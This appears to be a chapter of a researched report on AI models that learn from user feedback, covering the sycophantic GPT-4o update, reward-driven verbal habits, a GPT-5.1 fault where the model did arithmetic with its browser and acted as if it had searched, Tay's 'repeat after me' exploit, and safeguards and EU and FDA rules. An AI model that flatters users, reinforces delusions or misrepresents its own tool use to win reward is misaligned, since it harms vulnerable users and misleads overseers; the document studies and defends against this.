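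OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs ratings and also on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that relying on user feedback increased daily use of ChatGPT so much that one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. But prerelease versions that had learned heavily from user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, they write. For a large commercial chatbot, this is unusually direct evidence that learning from users can make a model more popular without making it more capable. The evidence comes from unnamed insiders, though, and science tests miss much of what people want help with.

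### Why OpenAI released it

Before a release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety tests, had experienced staff try it, and ran a small A/B test. Results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, but flattery mainly harms users without malicious intent.

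OpenAI did not measure sycophancy as part of its release process, although its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. Staff were also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the checks before a release.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate versions and put a handful through A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision and that it had relied on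 the positive signals from users.

Those signals were less independent than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the model had been trained to do, which was to win thumbs-up ratings. The testers' unease was one of the few warnings that didn't depend on what users liked. It's hard to judge whether OpenAI should have acted on it, because nobody outside the company knows how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down.

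Users exposed the problem within two days, which somewhat supports Cursor's argument that real users are hard to fool. But they were reacting to an abrupt and extreme change. GG had been in use for about a month without a rollback.

### Whether the repairs worked

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it also promised to change its release process. It would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on trials more seriously and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI said it might let volunteers try some versions early.

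There is good evidence that OpenAI began measuring sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But a model can learn to score well with a particular scorer, so tests by outsiders are more convincing.

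In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface. A language model played users with delusions or conspiracy theories in 14 scenarios, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after adjustment for severity, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. The two human graders agreed only moderately, although the main results were the same with either grader's scores.

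The researchers also tested models through OpenAI's developer API, and the results differed considerably from those in the chat interface. One model's behaviour in the API reversed completely between tests two months apart, although its name hadn't changed. An unannounced update would explain this, and would mean outsiders can't be sure which version they have tested.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models a conversation of up to 116 turns in which an assistant had encouraged a user's belief that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-4o was among the models that responded dangerously, while GPT-5.2 Instant was among the safer ones, which tended to intervene more firmly as the conversation grew longer. The test used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so its failures can't have come from a reward that OpenAI added a year later.

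A researcher playing a vulnerable user had produced that conversation with GPT-5 Instant in September 2025, a month after OpenAI reported the fall in sycophancy. By the end, the model had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researcher deliberately steered the conversation, so it doesn't show how often this would happen, but low sycophancy scores on single answers evidently didn't prevent it.

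Other evidence suggests that OpenAI kept some of its promises about testing and communication. When it made GPT-5 slightly warmer, it announced the change and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to the notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum. In October 2025, OpenAI created new tests for emotional reliance. It is harder to find out whether flattery has ever led the company to block a release, because a version that never reaches users leaves little public trace.

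Commercial pressure to please users also returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues write that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on them.

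OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that some of them were deeply attached to it. Their ratings would have counted in its favour. Later models seem to have kept improving. *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (Digital Trends, October 2026) reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

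### How goblins spread through several models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious fault that was harder to remove. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar in the way it talked to them. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across the words a few times. "Goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Nobody was alarmed at that point, but with GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was big enough for OpenAI to investigate again.

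In ChatGPT, 66.7% of the mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also designed a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during training, and this reward was not based on users' ratings. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, the reward tended to give answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than other answers to the same tasks. Nobody had intended this, but metaphors with creatures in them evidently counted as playful.

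OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions had doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% of other answers. Side effects like this are to be expected because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights.

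The habit could then pass into later training through the data. OpenAI reuses some answers that its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

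OpenAI's explanation is more convincing than its account of the GPT-4o update because several comparisons support it. But OpenAI didn't report training a model without the reward to see whether it stopped mentioning goblins.

Users' ratings didn't cause this problem, but the case is relevant to live feedback. A company that updates a model repeatedly may also train on the model's own answers, particularly those that users liked, and any habit in those answers carries over into the next version. There may also be no obvious checkpoint to restore. OpenAI could undo the April update by going back a month, but the goblin habit had built up over several models, and going back to a version without it would have lost months of other improvements.

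### A reward for pretending to search

GPT-5.1 had a second fault, which OpenAI called calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaved as if it had searched the web. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. Like Composer's broken tool calls, it came from a mistake in how the developers scored the model's work, but users were unlikely to notice it because a correct sum looks the same whether or not the model searched the web.

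In a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that a new kind of test would have revealed the problem before release. The researchers randomly sample real conversations with the current model, remove identifying information about users, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next answer, and another model checks it for known and new kinds of misbehaviour.

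Across the GPT-5 releases the researchers studied, this method predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common much better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did. For the types that both methods covered and whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulated tools didn't behave enough like the real ones.

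### Microsoft's Tay

People often cite Tay as an early example of a chatbot that learned offensive behavior from its users. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016, telling people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company had overlooked.

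According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), users attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay by writing "repeat after me", and Tay repeated what followed. Repeating text requires no learning. Microsoft wrote that it had expected Tay to improve through conversations, but it didn't mention rewards or reinforcement learning, or explain how the system changed in response to users. The incident shows how quickly hostile users can find a weakness in a public chatbot, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a company trains a model on ratings.

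### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A published incident report shows that a failure can get past a particular company's checks and reach users. It can also reveal details that outsiders could hardly discover, such as the objections to HH or the goblins in GPT-5.5's training data. The dates and measurements in these reports are generally more reliable than the explanations, since a company can observe when it released an update but usually has to infer why the model misbehaved.

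By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o. If that count includes the one it withdrew, the failure rate was one in five, or 20%. Counting GG as a second failure raises it to 40%. Neither figure would apply to other companies, or to Composer, which is updated several times a day, and both leave out any failures that nobody noticed.

The faults people notice aren't a fair sample either. Anyone can search a million answers for the word "goblin", but finding answers that agree too readily with a user's guess about an illness takes medical knowledge and often information about the user. Companies also decide which faults to write about, and a habit of mentioning goblins is less embarrassing than most.

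Harm to users is even harder to count. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Digital Trends reported that by October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These cases cover a much longer period than the few days HH was in use, and they don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but as Nicholls and colleagues point out, some people have delusions whether or not they use a chatbot.

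Estimating rates requires a representative sample and the same measurement before and after each release, as in the study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Their figure of 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns is a real rate, although it excludes business customers and depends on how well a language model can recognise misbehaviour. It measures how often one model misbehaves rather than how often an update makes a model worse. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations but only four releases, all from one company.

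## Safeguards and legal rules for models that change after release

Safety test results apply only to the checkpoint that developers tested. Cursor could replace Composer's weights about every five hours, so by the end of a week-long test, the tested checkpoint would be more than 30 checkpoints out of date. Developers of such models need tests quick enough to repeat for every checkpoint, and ways to limit the damage from faults that the tests miss. Regulators have a similar problem, because they traditionally approve a product once, before it goes on sale.

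### Tests that block a release

A release gate is a set of tests with pass marks that the company sets in advance. Software runs every candidate checkpoint through the tests, and the company releases only those that pass. Gates are good at catching sudden losses of ability and known kinds of misbehaviour. Cursor uses one for Composer but hasn't published how often it stops a release. There is better evidence for OpenAI's method, in which a candidate model responds to real, recent conversations. For most large changes in misbehaviour, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall.

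A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the one it replaces can miss a slow decline. Suppose it accepts a checkpoint that scores up to 1% worse, because a difference that small could be noise. At five releases a day, a model could lose 1% of its score 150 times in a month and end with 22% of its original score, without failing the gate. The company can prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

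Rare faults are harder to catch. If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. A gate also misses faults that its prompts don't trigger, as standard sycophancy tests missed the models that targeted susceptible users. A gate for a model that learns from its users should therefore include long conversations with simulated users who are lonely, easily led or wrong about something important. If developers keep adjusting the training until a checkpoint passes, the gate gradually becomes another reward, so they also need some test prompts that they never use to guide those adjustments.

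### Gradual rollout, holdout groups and rollback

In a gradual rollout, the company gives a new checkpoint to perhaps 1% of users, looks for problems, then extends it to 10% and finally to everyone. This limits the number of users who encounter a fault that appears only in real use. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first 10,000 conversations, and a 95% chance in the first 30,000.

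A slower rollout of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have exposed fewer people to it, but this would have helped only if staff had been checking for flattery, since users in the A/B test liked the new version. Slow rollouts also conflict with learning from fresh data, because when 1% of users have the new checkpoint, the other 99% produce off-policy data.

A holdout group is a random set of users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else receives the updates. It can reveal the combined effect of many updates that each looked harmless when compared with the previous version.

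Holdout groups can also show whether a system has changed its users. In a study published in 2015, Google researchers showed random groups of people different numbers of advertisements for weeks or months, then showed all the groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from a change in the people. The researchers found that people who saw too many poor advertisements learned to ignore advertisements, and Google halved the number of search advertisements it showed on phones. A chatbot company could ask its holdout group and the users of its updated models to rate the same set of honest and flattering answers after six months. If the users of the updated models rated the flattering answers higher than the holdout group did, the updates had probably changed their standards.

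None of the published tests described in earlier sections, in which language models were trained on live feedback, included such a comparison. Holdouts are unpopular partly because some of the people who don't receive the improvements will leave, which makes those who remain less comparable to the users who did receive them. The company must also measure something other than the reward, or it will learn only that training raised the reward.

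Rollback, which means restoring an earlier checkpoint, is the quickest complete repair for bad weights if the company has kept a good version and can recognise it. If staff discover a fault after 30 days of five releases a day, they have 150 checkpoints to search. If the fault persisted once it appeared, they can find where it started in at most eight tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding the half that can't contain the start. The older version may still have the same fault, as the one OpenAI restored in April 2025 did.

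After a company restores a model's earlier weights, the next update can bring a bad habit back, because the conversations the model learned it from are still in the training data and a reward model trained on them may still score it highly. The company therefore needs to record which data and which version of the reward went into each checkpoint, and restore or repair those too.

### Limits on drift

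A developer can also restrict what training can change. The usual methods are applying a KL penalty against a fixed reference version, training only a small adapter, and restarting each round of training from the original checkpoint. These methods address forgetting and over-optimisation, and the long-run experiments provide fairly good evidence for them, though mostly from small models.

A limit on average drift can allow a large change that affects few people. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer rises from 1% to 90% for the most susceptible 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The KL divergence is 3.8 for the susceptible users but only 0.08 on average. A harmless change, such as giving everyone brief rather than long answers 69% of the time instead of 50%, produces about the same average. Developers should therefore measure drift separately for different kinds of users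 and topics, although they may not know in advance which groups matter.

### Judges and rewards

A separate judge is a model or group of people that scores answers by standards that training can't alter. It prevents a model from earning more reward by grading its own answers more leniently. Kongsilp's simulations support this precaution, since the models that judged their own work lost their gains.

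A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the model's answers change, so the company has to keep updating it with evidence from outside the training process. It also helps to have a second judge that is used only to choose checkpoints, as Meta did with AdLlama. Two judges may make the same mistakes if they come from the same language model, and neither can detect a failed booking from a conversation that never mentions it.

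In a reward audit, staff examine the scoring before the model has had time to exploit it. They can prepare pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a compliment, a needless goodbye or a confident tone, and see which version each reward scores higher. OpenAI compared answers with and without "goblin" in this way, but only after the habit had spread. Staff should also check the score for every possible outcome, including errors, silence and clarifying questions. That check would probably have revealed that Cursor was discarding Composer's broken tool calls instead of penalising them.

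An audit's main weakness is that it covers only the features somebody thought to test. It depends less on human guesses if a language model searches recent answers for new habits, as in Dynalize. The audit must also cover the combined reward, because the changes behind the GPT-4o update looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately.

Using several rewards makes it harder for a model to succeed by exploiting one of them, but the way the company combines them matters. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.9 for approval and 0.2 for accuracy, while an honest one scores 0.5 and 0.6. If approval has 60% of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.54. If the company instead counts approval only when accuracy is at least 0.5, the flattering answer gets no credit for approval. Han and colleagues suggested a similar rule for users' heart reactions. Even with this rule, training will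 still favour the most flattering of the answers that pass, and the model can gain more by exploiting the accuracy score.

Most of these methods have been used for years in other software, but no published comparison shows how much each one reduces harm in a large model that learns from its users. The failures described in earlier sections are a reason to use several methods at once, particularly ones that don't depend on user approval.

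### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or deciding university admissions, and AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III purposes, providers do this check themselves, according to the European Commission's web page *Article 43*.

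Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Article 43 makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE concludes that learning from users' feedback can qualify, as long as the results stay within the limits the provider assessed.

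Article 15 of the AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Providers must design the system to make such loops as unlikely as they can, and must counteract any that still occur. This requirement appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the performance reviews of a company's employees. If it starts with a slight preference for applicants from large cities, the company will hire more of them, and the tool will receive more reviews of them but none of the applicants it rejected. The article doesn't prescribe a method for counteracting this, but one remedy is to interview a few lower-ranked applicants at random, which is a form of exploration.

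Other articles turn some of the technical safeguards into legal duties. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider set beforehand, much like a release gate. Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data. If a provider has reason to think that a system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

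Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, 2026. The amendments postponed the requirements to December 2, 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Article 43, under which providers assess compliance with the requirements, wasn't postponed, but it can have little effect until the requirements apply.

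High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. One of the Act's recitals treats a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. This creates a difficulty for providers of older systems that learn continuously, because those systems had no initial assessment in which the provider could have planned the changes.

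The boundary is also unclear for newer systems. CERRE describes a retail chain that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the chain adds video analysis and starts using the system for internal promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the model on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, whether that counts depends largely on what was anticipated in the first assessment.

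This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A plan that allows "improvements based on user feedback" would permit nearly anything, including changes that make the model flatter users more. A plan would provide real protection if it stated which data, rewards and error rates are acceptable. Since many providers will assess themselves, the quality of these plans may depend on how closely the authorities inspect them.

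### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The methods should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to the 2024 version. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

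For example, a plan for software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays of adults might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network every three months on new images from the same types of scanner, using labels that three radiologists have agreed on. Before releasing each new version, the manufacturer would have to test it on a fixed set of 300 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would have to be at least 90%, and it could raise no more false alarms than the current version.

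After three months, the manufacturer retrains the network as planned. The new version detects 285 of the 300 collapsed lungs (95%), and the lower end of the interval is about 92%. False alarms haven't increased. This change is within the plan, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

The manufacturer then decides to learn from doctors' reactions, because they are cheaper than radiologists' labels. The training program will treat every warning a doctor dismisses as a false alarm. The network, the patients and the purpose remain the same, but the change falls outside the plan because the labels come from a different source. A busy doctor may dismiss a correct warning, and the software would then learn to give fewer warnings in similar cases. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission,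 and the manufacturer would have to find out whether this one does.

The plan is useful here because it specifies the source of the reward as well as the required detection rate. If it had specified only the detection rate, the manufacturer could have switched to rewarding the model based on doctors' clicks without anyone outside the company considering the danger.

Experience with such plans is limited so far. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change over time. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most manufacturers of AI devices weren't using the plans. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the EU AI Act's exception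 for planned learning fits with the separate law on medical devices.

A plan for one device can also omit that device's effects on others. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds according to the first one's risk scores. A planned update makes those scores more accurate for elderly patients but also changes their distribution, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the second system has not changed.

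### Consent and privacy

Learning from users also requires permission to use what they write. AI companies usually obtain it through their terms of service and a setting that users can turn off. Under its 2025 policies, OpenAI could train on conversations from ChatGPT's personal plans unless the user opted out, but it excluded business customers by default. If users who had opted out pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still use the whole conversation for training. Someone who reports a bad answer about an illness may not realise that this lets OpenAI train on everything they wrote about the illness.

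In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The consent switch in the notice was on by default. Anthropic said it would keep data for up to five years from those who agreed, compared with 30 days for those who didn't, and it left its business terms unchanged. A switch that starts on produces much more data than one that starts off, but it is weaker evidence that people made a considered choice.

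Opting out affects what the model learns. If companies mostly exclude business conversations, and people with sensitive problems are more likely to opt out, the remaining feedback will overrepresent casual use. The model may then learn a style that pleases casual users and apply it to legal questions.

If a user withdraws permission after a model has trained on their conversation, the company can delete the conversation from its files but can't easily remove its influence from the model's weights. To do that, it would have to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the conversation. Giving each customer a separate adapter makes deletion easier, because the company can discard one without affecting the others.

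Networks sometimes memorise unusual pieces of text, such as an address, and repeat them to other people. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how far any one person's data can move the weights and adding random noise to each update. Google has used it to train the models that predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard. The same limit makes it harder for a few hostile users to change a model for everyone, but it also reduces the effect of correct complaints that only a few users make.

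European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as users' consent or a legitimate interest that the company argues outweighs the effect on users. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act also requires providers' data practices to take account of the purpose for which they originally collected personal data. Safeguards can conflict with privacy, because investigating a bad update requires old conversations. Article 19 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

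Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. A person may be happy for a company to learn from their questions without realising that it is giving them a less tested model to see how they react. CERRE notes that companies sometimes ask users to opt in to such tests, which is clearer permission than a clause in the terms of service.

### Systems that the rules leave out

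Most of the deployed systems described earlier fall outside the rules on planned changes. ChatGPT, Composer, Meta's chatbot and YouTube's recommender are not medical devices, and their general purposes don't appear in Annex III. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, a system is high-risk under that annex only if its intended purpose matches a listed use. The FDA's definition of a device also depends on intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. If a company doesn't intend its general assistant for medical use, it therefore doesn't need a change control plan for it, even if millions of people ask the assistant about their symptoms.

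The rules are less clear when a customer uses a general assistant for a high-risk task. A company that builds a tool on top of the assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But CERRE considers it uncertain how the rules apply when personnel staff merely use the assistant to compare CVs. General assistants also lack an initial conformity assessment, so regulators have no approved baseline for judging whether an update has changed the assistant too much.

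The Act is also unclear about A/B tests of unreleased general-purpose models. It exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing "in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. CERRE warns that a strict interpretation would burden ordinary development, while a loose one would weaken the Act.

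Some other EU rules do apply to these products. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, with additional ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the technique's objective or only its effect. It might therefore cover an assistant that had learned from thumbs-up ratings to encourage a gambler, but a court would first have to decide whether a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative if nobody at the company chose it.
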